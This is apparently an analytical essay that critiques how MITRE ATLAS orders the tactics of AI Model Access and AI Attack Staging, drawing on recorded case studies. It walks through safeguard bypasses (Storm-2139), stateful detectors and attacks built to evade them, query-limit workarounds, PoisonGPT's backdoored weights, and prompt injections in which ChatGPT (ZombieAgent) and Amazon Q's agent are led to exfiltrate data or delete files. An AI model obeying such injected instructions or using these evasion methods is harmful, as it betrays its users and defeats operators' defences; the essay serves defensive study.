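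MITRE could add the missing labels, but Craft Adversarial Data includes manual modification by trial and error, which is how people write many jailbreaks. Nearly every attack that uses a prompt could then have a staging step, and the entry would largely duplicate Prompt Crafting. A smaller change would extend only white-box optimization, black-box optimization and black-box transfer to generative models. That would add optimized pictures and text to the staging column and leave handwritten prompts where they are.

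### Deepfakes and generated commands

In the two newest staging techniques, Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands, the attacker uses a generative model but may not be attacking any model. MITRE labels Generate Deepfakes as applying to predictive AI and enterprise systems, and Generate Malicious Commands as applying only to enterprise systems.

Some deepfakes target a model. For example, an attacker might make a video of someone else's face to fool a bank's automated identity check. This fits AI Attack Staging well because the attacker prepares the video to make a model give the wrong answer.

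Other deepfakes target people. MITRE's entry for Deepfake-Assisted Phishing cites a reported scam in which a fake chief financial officer cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It also contains the nearest thing to an explanation of where deepfakes belong, saying that attackers may generate them "in preparation for" a phishing campaign. (The entry has only the lowest maturity rating, Feasible, although its own text describes extensive real campaigns.)

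MITRE defines AI Attack Staging as preparing an attack on an AI model. Recording a deepfake voicemail involves preparation, but its target is an employee rather than a model. Even the idea of preparation fits poorly when an attacker imitates someone on a live video call, because the software generates the deepfake while the victim watches.

Generating commands with a language model is often less like preparation. MITRE's example is APT28, a Russian state hacking group, which used a language model hosted on Hugging Face in a campaign with the LAMEHUG malware. MITRE says that generating commands can help attackers adapt to different environments and make their activity harder to detect, since the commands keep changing. An attacker may also use a language model that is already on the victim's system. In that case, the attacker has broken in before the model writes the command, and the command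 may run moments later. Generating commands in this way would fit more naturally under Execution than under a tactic about preparing an attack on a model.

If generated content counts as prepared material, it is hard to justify placing recorded deepfakes and prompts under different tactics. An attacker can make either one for later use, which would put both in AI Attack Staging, and can make either before contacting the target, which would put both in Resource Development. MITRE puts obtaining a generative model under Resource Development and using it to make a deepfake under AI Attack Staging. Separating a tool from what it produces is sensible, but the same rule would put a prompt written for one particular product under AI Attack Staging.

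MITRE can record attackers' use of AI without an AI Attack Staging tactic, as it does in ATT&CK. MITRE's October 2026 update adds a campaign involving an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and MITRE has to classify everything in that campaign under ordinary tactics.

### Storm-2139

The case of Storm-2139 brings these problems together. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that collected customers' login credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts for generative AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Some members built tools for bypassing the services' safeguards, others adapted and supplied the tools, and users generated prohibited pictures, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people it said were behind the scheme, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong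 Kong and Vietnam, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025). MITRE records the case in nine steps:

| Step | What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members built a tool called de3u for using the AI services and bypassing their safeguards | Resource Development |
| 2 | The group acquired infrastructure for selling access | Resource Development |
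| 3 | It set up a server that relayed its customers' requests | Resource Development |
| 4 | It entered accounts with the exposed credentials | Initial Access |
| 5 | Members and customers sent prompts to Azure OpenAI through de3u | AI Model Access |
| 6 | They got past the safeguards and content filters | Defense Evasion |
| 7 | Users generated abusive pictures | AI Attack Staging |
| 8 | The pictures could harm the people they depicted | Impact |
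| 9 | The owners of the stolen accounts lost money | Impact |

The fourth and fifth steps fit their tactics well, but the seventh is a much weaker fit. The attack on the model had already succeeded by then, and neither of the remaining steps involves another attack on a model. MITRE's entry for deepfakes describes using them for phishing or to fool AI systems, but here the users wanted the pictures themselves.

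MITRE files the work that most resembles staging under other tactics. The group built a tool for one kind of target, and MITRE files that under Resource Development. The group also kept rewording blocked prompts until they got past the filters, and MITRE files that under Defense Evasion. Repeatedly altering a malware file until a detector accepted it would have been manual modification, which is a staging technique.

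MITRE's existing External Harms entry, under Impact, fits the pictures better than a staging entry. There is a case for recording them as prepared material, because someone can make a picture privately and do more harm by sharing it later, but the preparation would be for harming a person. External Harms covers attackers who abuse their access to a system, and use its capabilities, to cause harm outside it. An analyst could use it for both making the pictures and the harm to the people in them, with no staging step in between. The financial harm probably didn't come last either, since the account owners may have started losing money as soon as the group used their accounts.

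## Where can a defender see or interrupt access and staging?

In the kill chain of Hutchins and colleagues, stopping any one phase stops the attempt. For AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, stopping a step has this effect only if the defender can see or block it and the attacker has no other way to get what it provides. Many steps fail at least one condition.

### What leaves a trace

The table shows what a company could observe of the steps an attacker might take to get banned pictures past its image filter.

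| Step | What the company could observe |
|---|---|
| Opening an account | Registration and payment details, which may be false, and an IP address |
| Querying the API | Every input and output, if the company keeps logs |
| Stealing the model file from a server | Logins, file access and an unusual transfer |
| Changing training data on the company's systems | The change, if the company keeps a history of the data |
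| Changing public data that the company later downloads | Nothing at the time, but the altered records arrive with the download |
| Training a proxy on public data | Nothing |
| Crafting a picture on a proxy or a stolen copy | Nothing |
| Rehearsing the attack on a copy | Nothing |
| Sending the finished picture | The picture |

MITRE recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models, partly because the logs may deter attackers who want to stay hidden. After an attack, the logs also show which answers an account collected, and so what a copy of the model could have learned from them.

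Cloud providers may be able to see some of the offline work. MITRE notes that staging can require expensive computing power, and that attackers may use free or rented cloud machines, sometimes several at once to avoid detection. But training a proxy looks much like training any other model, and cloud providers can't observe attackers who use their own hardware.

MITRE's catalogues give defenders little help in finding the traces that do exist. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through digital artifacts, such as files and network traffic. If an attack affects an artifact that a defence monitors, D3FEND lists the defence as one that may help. MITRE added ATLAS to D3FEND's search and inference tools in a version released after April 2026, according to its *D3FEND UI Change Log*. But in late August 2026, Train Proxy via Replication and Verify Attack still had no artifacts, so D3FEND linked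 neither to a defence.

The victim can log every query used for replication, so the gap there is in the catalogue. The gap for Verify Attack is partly due to the technique itself, because an attacker can rehearse offline without leaving the victim any trace.

ATT&CK covers detection in much more detail than ATLAS. Its April 2026 version for company systems has 697 detection strategies and 1,758 analytics, according to MITRE. The July 2026 ATLAS data contain 37 mitigations but nothing comparable for detection. MITRE (2026) has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so it could add detection entries fairly quickly.

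### What each mitigation obstructs

The mitigations that MITRE links to the two tactics mostly obstruct one route to an attack and leave others open.

| Mitigation | What it obstructs | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing less about the model | Building a proxy that resembles the target | Replication, or a general-purpose public proxy |
| Releasing fewer models and datasets | White-box crafting, training a proxy on similar data | Replication, searching through the API |
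| Giving coarser outputs | Searches that use scores, some attacks on privacy | Label-only searches, transfer from a public proxy |
| Limiting queries | Replication, searching through the API | Spreading queries over many accounts, attacks that need few queries |
| Controlling access to stored models | Theft of the model file | Attacks through the API, models already on customers' devices |
| Controlling access to the API | Opening accounts, querying | Stolen credentials, resold access, transfer through someone else's product |
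| Hardening the model | The effect of the finished input | Larger changes, inputs that still succeed |

Limiting disclosure is the only mitigation that MITRE links to the use of a pre-trained proxy. It can help because a proxy can work better when it shares the target's architecture. But secrecy would not have stopped Li and colleagues, who used public image encoders to fool commercial models.

A company can also keep its models off customers' devices. MITRE suggests running models in the cloud and computing their input features there too. This would have prevented much of the attack on Cylance, in which the researchers found the model and the feature extraction code on their own machine. But an antivirus product that relied on a remote model would have to work without it when the connection failed, and so would a phone's face unlock. Companies that need a model on the device for this reason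 can't use this mitigation.

Coarser outputs give the attacker less information per query, but near the decision boundary the label alone is enough to guide a search. Suppose a filter bans any picture that scores above 0.5. If a small change lowers a picture's score from 0.501 to 0.491, the label changes from "banned" to "allowed", and the attacker learns that the change helped without seeing the score.

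The repeated halving that HopSkipJumpAttack uses finds the boundary in few queries. Ten queries narrow it down to about a thousandth (1/2¹⁰) of the original distance between an allowed picture and a banned one. The company can't hide this information without hiding the filter's decision, which is what its customers pay for. Hiding scores slows the search, sometimes by a lot, but doesn't prevent it.

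MITRE recommends coarser outputs only for predictive AI. This limit makes sense for chatbots that return only text, because less informative text would make the product worse. It makes less sense for language models that return scores, since OpenAI and Google used a form of this mitigation against Carlini and colleagues' attack.

Hardening lowers the chance that an attacker's input works, but it doesn't stop the attacker from crafting or testing it. Some methods on MITRE's list are less useful than others. One of these is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues defeated using an undefended proxy model.

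### How far a query limit goes

A limit on queries per account delays an attack by a time that is easy to calculate:

days = queries needed / (accounts × queries allowed per account per day)

If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days on one account but one day on 100 accounts. Splitting the queries works even if each one depends on the previous answer, because the attacker can send successive queries from different accounts. The table applies the same limit to three attacks from earlier experiments.

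| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' proxy for Amazon or Google, with sampling | 2,000 | 20 days | Less than a day |
| Square Attack's full schedule | 10,000 | 100 days | 1 day |
| Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack (median) | 2.7 million | 74 years | 270 days |

The limit helps most against the least efficient attacks, so it delays newer label-only methods much less.

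A company also has to set the limit high enough for its largest honest customers. A website might need to check 50,000 uploads a day, and an attacker with the same limit could send 10,000 queries in under five hours at a steady rate. The company could give high limits only to customers whose identities it has verified. An attacker would then have to forge a convincing business or use many small accounts.

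The distillation campaigns against Claude used the second approach, averaging about 670 exchanges per account. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, each account could have reached that average within a week. A lifetime limit of 100 would only have raised the number of accounts needed for 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 to 160,000, and it would have made the service useless to most honest customers.

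Query limits are therefore only as strong as the barriers to opening accounts. MITRE recommends checking users' identities, combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas, and monitoring for account rotation, stolen credentials and requests spread across many accounts. It acknowledges that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or use an offline model. If a verified account costs an attacker $5, for example, 100 accounts add $500 to the cost of an attack. That might deter someone who wants to post one banned picture, but not a company trying to copy a valuable model.

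### Linking related queries

An attacker can change accounts between queries but usually still sends many slight variations of one picture during a search. A detector that keeps a record of earlier queries can look for these variations. Researchers call this stateful detection.

*Blacklight* (2020) introduced a fast way to detect pictures that closely resemble earlier ones, without comparing them pixel by pixel. It rounds the pixel values and hashes many overlapping segments of each picture, because changing one pixel would completely change an ordinary hash of the whole picture. A small change affects only some of the segments, and rounding hides some of the smallest changes. A selection of the hashes serves as the picture's fingerprint. When a new picture arrives, the detector looks for earlier fingerprints that share hashes with it and flags the picture if the number of matches passes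 a threshold.

*Blacklight* often detected attacks after a handful of queries, although the attacks needed several thousand to succeed, so a defender could often stop the search near its start. If the defender blocks only the account, the attacker can continue from a new one. The detector can prevent this by comparing queries across accounts and rejecting pictures that match.

The researchers also gave simulated attackers an unrealistic advantage, a perfect estimate of the target's gradient at each query. Blacklight detected all of the attacks that imitated Carlini-Wagner, a white-box method, and 81% of those that imitated projected gradient descent. The lower rate may be because projected gradient descent can succeed in very few steps. Stateful detection depends on seeing several related queries, so a better-informed attacker who needs fewer queries is harder to detect.

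Detection of this kind can also catch label-only searches, which hiding scores can't stop. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested several of these searches against the detector Blacklight. Blacklight caught one existing attack in 95% of runs and the others in every run. But it never caught the paper's own attack, which used randomness to make successive queries look less alike. Good results against existing attacks therefore don't show how well a detector will do against an attack designed to avoid it.

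*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a newer detector and tests it against OARS, an attack designed to adapt to stateful defences. OARS still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that any attempt to get around the detector's strict first phase would need similarly large changes, but this prediction is untested and so is weaker evidence than the OARS result. Noise also matters less when no person will look at the input, as with a malware file.

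The same paper discusses attacks that rely on extra information about a model's adversarial examples. Without it, an attacker would have to estimate that information by sending many similar queries, which existing detectors would probably flag. Other researchers are developing defences that don't rely on this kind of detection alone. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), for example, targets adaptive attacks that use scores, but label-only attacks remain a separate problem.

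A stateful detector can also flag honest customers. A photographer may upload twenty nearly identical pictures of the same scene, and a video service may send consecutive frames. If a filter checks a million pictures from honest customers a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it rejects 1,000. The company can reduce this number by requiring more matches before the filter flags a picture, but that also lets attackers send more similar queries before they are caught.

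Similarity between queries is also a poor sign of model extraction, because someone copying a language model can send millions of prompts on different subjects. The company then has to look for patterns across accounts, as Anthropic did. An attacker who prepares a picture on a public proxy model avoids both approaches, because the finished picture may be the only query sent to the target.

### Which steps are points of defence?

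The stored model is the point of defence that best fits the kill chain. Stealing it requires an ordinary intrusion, with logins and file transfers that security teams already know how to monitor. Stopping the theft ends the attack if the attacker wanted the model file itself. If the goal was evasion, it only makes the attack harder, because the attacker loses exact gradients and private testing but can still use a proxy model or search for adversarial inputs through the API.

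A company can defend at the API when the attacker needs many queries. It can check who opens an account, limit the account's use and look for related queries, and each measure can cover some of the others' gaps. Even together, they are much less useful against an adversarial picture that was finished before the attacker submitted it. Stopping the queries partway may prevent an attacker from finding a single adversarial picture, but a half-trained proxy model may already be useful to them.

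Defenders have an unusual opportunity to interrupt poisoning, because the victim often carries out the decisive step by training the model. A company can't stop people from posting poisoned text, but it can decide which data to use and when to train. MITRE recommends cleaning the data, recording their sources and testing the model for backdoors before deployment. The tests may miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. A valid digital signature doesn't rule out a backdoor learned during training, because it shows only that nobody changed the model file after the developer signed it.

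The victim cannot intervene while an attacker trains a proxy on public data, crafts an input on it or rehearses on a private copy. The four mitigations that MITRE links to Black-Box Transfer in the ATLAS data support this. Hardening the model, using several models together, cleaning inputs and detecting adversarial inputs all protect the target or act on the input when it arrives, but none stops the attacker from making it.

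A defender can still learn about these offline steps after an attack. A company that catches an adversarial picture could test it on public image encoders. If the picture also fools them, the attacker may have used them as proxies, and the company could use the same encoders to produce examples for retraining its filter.

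## Do recorded attacks follow the order of the matrix?

The July 2026 release of the ATLAS data contains 68 case studies, enough to check whether recorded attacks run from left to right across the matrix. The file lists the steps of each case by technique number, so the first entry for EchoLeak describes the eleventh of its twelve steps. MITRE's current data format also links each step to the next, and these links give the order of the steps in the attack.

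If the columns were a timeline, an attacker would gain access to the model (column 4 of 16), carry out most of an intrusion, and only then prepare the attack on the model (column 13).

### Which tactic begins first?

The answer depends on how one counts. The totals in the table follow these rules:

- A case contains a tactic if at least one step has that tactic's tag, whatever the technique.
- A tactic begins at the lowest-numbered step with its tag.
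- A step that describes what an attacker could have done counts the same as one that somebody carried out.

| What the case contains | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both tactics, Model Access first | 11 |
| Both tactics, Attack Staging first | 3 |
| Model Access only | 14 |
| Attack Staging only | At least 10 |
| Neither | At most 30 |

AI Model Access begins before AI Attack Staging in 11 of the 14 cases with both tactics. If either order were equally likely, Access would begin first in 11 or more of the 14 only about 3% of the time, but the cases aren't a random sample. Access tends to come first because an attacker has to reach the target model before training a proxy on its answers or querying it to search for an adversarial input.

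Eight other columns lie between the two tactics in the matrix, but in these 11 cases there are never more than two steps between the first access and the first staging, and in four cases there are none. For example, researchers who attacked Proofpoint's email filter sent emails through it to collect scores, and their next step was to train a copy of the filter on those scores.

In three of the 14 cases, the attackers return to one tactic after using the other. In one, a red team testing a face-identification service used its API to list the people it could recognize. The team then trained a proxy model on public data, used the proxy to optimize a pattern, printed the pattern and placed it in front of the camera. MITRE tags both using the API and placing the pattern as AI Model Access. The case counts as access first, although the harmful access came after the staging.

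Tactics in neighbouring columns also often occur out of order. Initial Access is column 3, just before AI Model Access, but AI Model Access begins first in 11 of the 18 cases that contain both. In one tax fraud, attackers had to get past a face-recognition model before they could enter the tax system. They did so by showing the face-recognition service a generated video of a victim's face.

AI Attack Staging is ten columns to the right of Initial Access in the matrix, but it begins before Initial Access in at least ten cases and after it in four. In PoisonGPT, researchers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They checked that its accuracy on a standard test had barely changed, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original. Initial Access comes later, when somebody downloads the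 model.

Across the whole matrix, only 11 of the 67 cases with more than one step proceed without ever moving back to a column further left. The order of the columns matches the order of the attacks better at the two ends of the matrix than in the middle. More than 50 of the 68 cases start with Reconnaissance or Resource Development, and more than two thirds end with Impact.

### Two thefts in opposite orders

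In the Azure exercise, a red team stole a model from Microsoft's cloud platform and used it to fool the production system. In the Google Photos study, researchers at Skyld extracted models from the Android app.

| Step | Azure exercise | Column | Google Photos study | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the model | 1, Reconnaissance | Identified the app's machine-learning framework and searched for its model files | 10, Discovery |
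| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | 3, Initial Access | Collected model files from several places in the app | 12, Collection |
| 3 | Found the model file and training data | 12, Collection | Extracted the files, intercepting some as the app decrypted them | 15, Exfiltration |
| 4 | Took the model and data out of the network | 15, Exfiltration | Gained full access to the models | 4, AI Model Access |
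| 5 | Crafted adversarial inputs offline on the stolen model | 13, AI Attack Staging | Could have crafted adversarial inputs | 13, AI Attack Staging |
| 6 | Reached the production model through an exposed API | 4, AI Model Access | Could have evaded or degraded the models | 16, Impact |
| 7 | Tested the inputs on the API | 13, AI Attack Staging | Could have reused or copied Google's technology | 16, Impact |
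| 8 | Sent the inputs again to evade the model | 16, Impact | | |

In both cases, exfiltration comes before staging because the attacker needs the stolen file to craft the attack. MITRE's definition of Exfiltration allows for this order, since it mentions data stolen "for use in staging future operations". In the other cases that contain both tactics, staging begins first and the attacker targets something else, such as documents or passwords. With the LAMEHUG malware, for instance, a language model wrote the commands, and the malware then collected the victim's files and sent them out. The matrix places Exfiltration near its right edge, which suits that kind of theft better than the theft of a model.

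The Azure exercise counts as staging first and the Google Photos study as access first, but the attackers did much the same thing. Skyld had full access to Google's models once it had the files, and MITRE recorded that as a step. The Azure team also had a complete model once it had the file, but MITRE recorded only the later use of the API as an access step. If MITRE had added Full AI Model Access after the fourth step, the Azure exercise would count as access first too.

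The cases differ in their API steps. The Azure team then tested its inputs on the production system, where the model might have changed or other checks might have caught them. Skyld's demonstration ended with the recovered models, so the case doesn't show whether an adversarial image made using them would have worked.

### How much depends on the tags?

Several other cases would count differently if an analyst changed one decision. The table applies each change separately to the original result of 11 to 3.

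| Case | Change | Access first | Staging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure exercise | Tag the theft of the model as giving full access | 12 | 2 |
| Google Photos study | Leave out steps that nobody carried out | 10 | 3 |
| Tax fraud with a face video | Add making the video as Generate Deepfakes | 11 | 4 |
| Evasion of a malware-traffic detector | Tag sending the altered traffic to the detector as access | 11 | 4 |
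| Models in exposed container registries | Tag changing the weights as staging instead of Persistence | 12 | 3 |

Access still comes first in most cases after any of these changes, but there is little evidence about staging-first attacks. If the Azure exercise counts as access first, only two staging-first cases remain, and in both someone made a deepfake before facing an automated identity check.

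The last row of the table reflects inconsistent tagging. MITRE tags changing a model's weights as AI Attack Staging in the PoisonGPT case, but as Persistence in the container-registry case. In the second case, researchers found 1,453 AI models in software packages that companies had left exposed on the internet, and MITRE notes that an attacker could have changed the models' weights. Both tactics are valid for this technique, but the researchers never changed the weights, so an analyst had to choose which aim a hypothetical attacker would have.

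Another case in the data closely resembles that of Storm-2139, the group that sold access to stolen accounts for generative AI services. In this second case, attackers also used stolen credentials to reach language models and set up a server that could resell the access. They tested the credentials by sending the models requests with an impossible maximum response length of −1 and reading the error messages. MITRE tags the use of the models in the Storm-2139 case as AI Model Access, but it tags these test requests as Discovery and lists no AI Model Access step in the second case.

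Evade AI Model, the technique of fooling a deployed model, appears in 18 cases. MITRE puts it under Impact in eight, Defense Evasion in six and Initial Access in four. It classifies fooling Proofpoint's email filter as Impact, the rightmost column, but fooling Kaspersky's malware detector as Defense Evasion, so that case moves back to column 8. Two cases that move backwards would run left to right if MITRE put their last step under Impact.

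The data can also make access look earlier and shorter than it was. In the Kaspersky case, MITRE says the researchers used the product "throughout this case study", but lists this access only once, as the third step. It treats continuous access to ChatGPT the same way in another case, where researchers found that the chatbot recommended a software package that didn't exist, registered the name themselves and counted more than 30,000 downloads. Listing continuous access once, near the start, is a reasonable way to keep a case short, but some attacks count as access first partly because of this convention.

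Some ATLAS records leave out steps. The record of Skylight Cyber's attack on Cylance lists six, including access to the product, use of its detailed logs and manual changes to malware. MITRE omits Full AI Model Access and Verify Attack, although the researchers had the whole model and tested their files against the full product. The listed steps are in the right order, but an analyst who knew only this record would underestimate how much access the researchers had and how much testing they did.

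### Who carried out the attacks?

Most of the evidence comes from people who were trying to demonstrate a weakness. Of the 26 most recent case studies, 19 are exercises and seven are incidents. At least 11 of the 14 cases with both tactics describe researchers or red teams. Only two clearly describe criminals, who used the tactics in opposite orders. Storm-2139 gained access to the models before generating pictures. In the other case, a fraudster bought a tool called ProKYC and made a false identity document and a matching selfie video, then opened an account with a financial service and showed the video to its identity check. Two cases are too few to establish which order real attackers usually follow.

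An exercise can also follow an order that an attacker wouldn't choose. Researchers may inspect a model thoroughly before attacking it because they want to explain why the attack works, while a criminal may try a simple trick first. In one incident, phishing sites got past a detector that compared logos because the attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched the logos, or left out the company's name. MITRE records no access to the detector before these changes. The attackers may have tested the changes beforehand, or they may have put up many sites and kept the ones that lasted.

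A case labeled "incident" may include steps that didn't happen. In July 2025, someone added a prompt to Amazon's Q coding extension telling an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. MITRE's list of steps describes the agent carrying out the deletion, but its summary quotes Amazon's security team as saying that a syntax error stopped the code from running. A count based only on the steps would include damage that Amazon says never occurred.

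Some incident records also leave out most of the attack. SesameOp is malware that received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API. Microsoft's investigators found that the intruder had been in the victim's system for months, but the ATLAS case has a single step, under Command and Control. This makes sense in a catalogue about AI, since the rest of the intrusion would belong in ATT&CK, but the case doesn't show where the AI-related step came in the attack.

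The collection is also changing quickly. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025, and the July 2026 data has 68. Ten of the first 33 contain both tactics, compared with four of the 35 added since. Many newer cases are about prompt injection, which MITRE can record without a staging step. MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to propose case studies, which may bring in more incidents but also more analysts with their own tagging habits. The counts therefore describe one release of ATLAS and can't show how common either tactic is in attacks generally.

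### Categories or a timetable?

A supporter of the matrix could reply that its columns are unordered categories, like ATT&CK's. The links between steps in the ATLAS data give each attack its own sequence. On this view, a case that goes from column 15 to column 4 would not be a problem for the matrix.

A good defence of the layout is that no single order would suit every case. Someone who copies a model through its API needs access before staging, while someone who prepares a deepfake for an identity check needs it afterwards. Moving AI Attack Staging to the left would suit some cases better and others worse, and it wouldn't help with attacks that alternate between the two tactics.

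But a defender can infer less from a category than from a phase. A defender who finds an adversarial input, which belongs in column 13, can't assume that anything in columns 1 to 12 happened first, as they could with the earlier phases in the kill chain of Hutchins and colleagues. At least ten cases with AI Attack Staging have no AI Model Access step recorded, although some of those attackers did have access.

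An attacker may also have already used tactics from columns further right than the one a defender detects. In the Azure exercise, the team had already taken the model out of the network when it began crafting inputs. A defender who read the matrix as a timeline might respond to the first suspicious input by guarding the model file against theft, when it would be more useful to find out who had already copied it.

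### One attack in three forms

Marking the eight techniques from the Azure exercise on the matrix makes it easy to see which ones also appear in other attacks, or which ones a company has defences for. But the marks don't show the order in which the techniques were used. White-Box Optimization and Verify Attack are both in column 13, and nothing there shows that the team had to reach the API between the two steps.

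Another way is to link the steps. In the ATLAS data, the eight steps of the Azure exercise form a single chain, which restores the order. But a link shows only what came next, and the next step doesn't always depend on the one before. The team could craft its inputs without the API, and may have been able to reach the API without stealing anything. A graph of what each step needed would look more like this:

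```
valid account → model file → theft → crafted inputs ──┐

├──→ test → evasion
exposed API ──────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

This graph is more useful to a defender than the chain. Closing the API would stop the test and the attack on the production system, but the team would keep its inputs and could use them if it found another way in. Preventing the theft would cut the upper branch, but the team could still have searched for an adversarial input by querying the API. A case study doesn't show that alternative because the team didn't take it, so an analyst would have to add it from knowledge of other attacks and mark that either route is enough.

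The ATLAS format allows branches. In ZombieAgent, researchers at the security firm Radware hid instructions in an email, which ChatGPT read when a user asked for help with their inbox. The attack then splits into two paths. On one, ChatGPT sends out mailbox data by opening a series of web addresses, each standing for one character. On the other, it collects the email addresses of the user's contacts and sends them the same instructions. MITRE links both paths to the step in which ChatGPT starts using its tools. A single numbered list would suggest that the spreading depended on the data theft.

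A third way is to classify the attack as a whole. *NIST AI 100-2* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The Azure exercise would look roughly like this:

| Dimension | Azure exercise |
|---|---|
| Stage of learning | After training, while the model is in use |
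| Goal | Making the model misjudge inputs |
| Capability | Changing inputs and querying the model |
| Knowledge | White-box, with the training data as well |

This form connects the exercise to the research literature. Someone choosing a defence can see at once that results from tests against attackers with only query access would be too optimistic. The ATLAS steps contain the same information, but a reader has to infer the attacker's white-box knowledge from the stolen file.

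The classification does not record how the team got that knowledge. An attacker who downloaded a published model and attacked a service built on it could have almost the same four entries, although the company would need different defences against the two attacks. The classification also gives only one value for the team's knowledge, which changed during the attack. The team knew only what it had gathered from outside until it found the model file, which gave it white-box knowledge.

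An analyst could combine the last two forms by recording the attacker's knowledge and capability at every step of the graph. Knowledge would change to white-box when the team obtained the model file in the Azure exercise, and when Skyld extracted the models in the Google Photos study. The graph would then show both thefts the same way, whether or not anyone had tagged them as AI Model Access.
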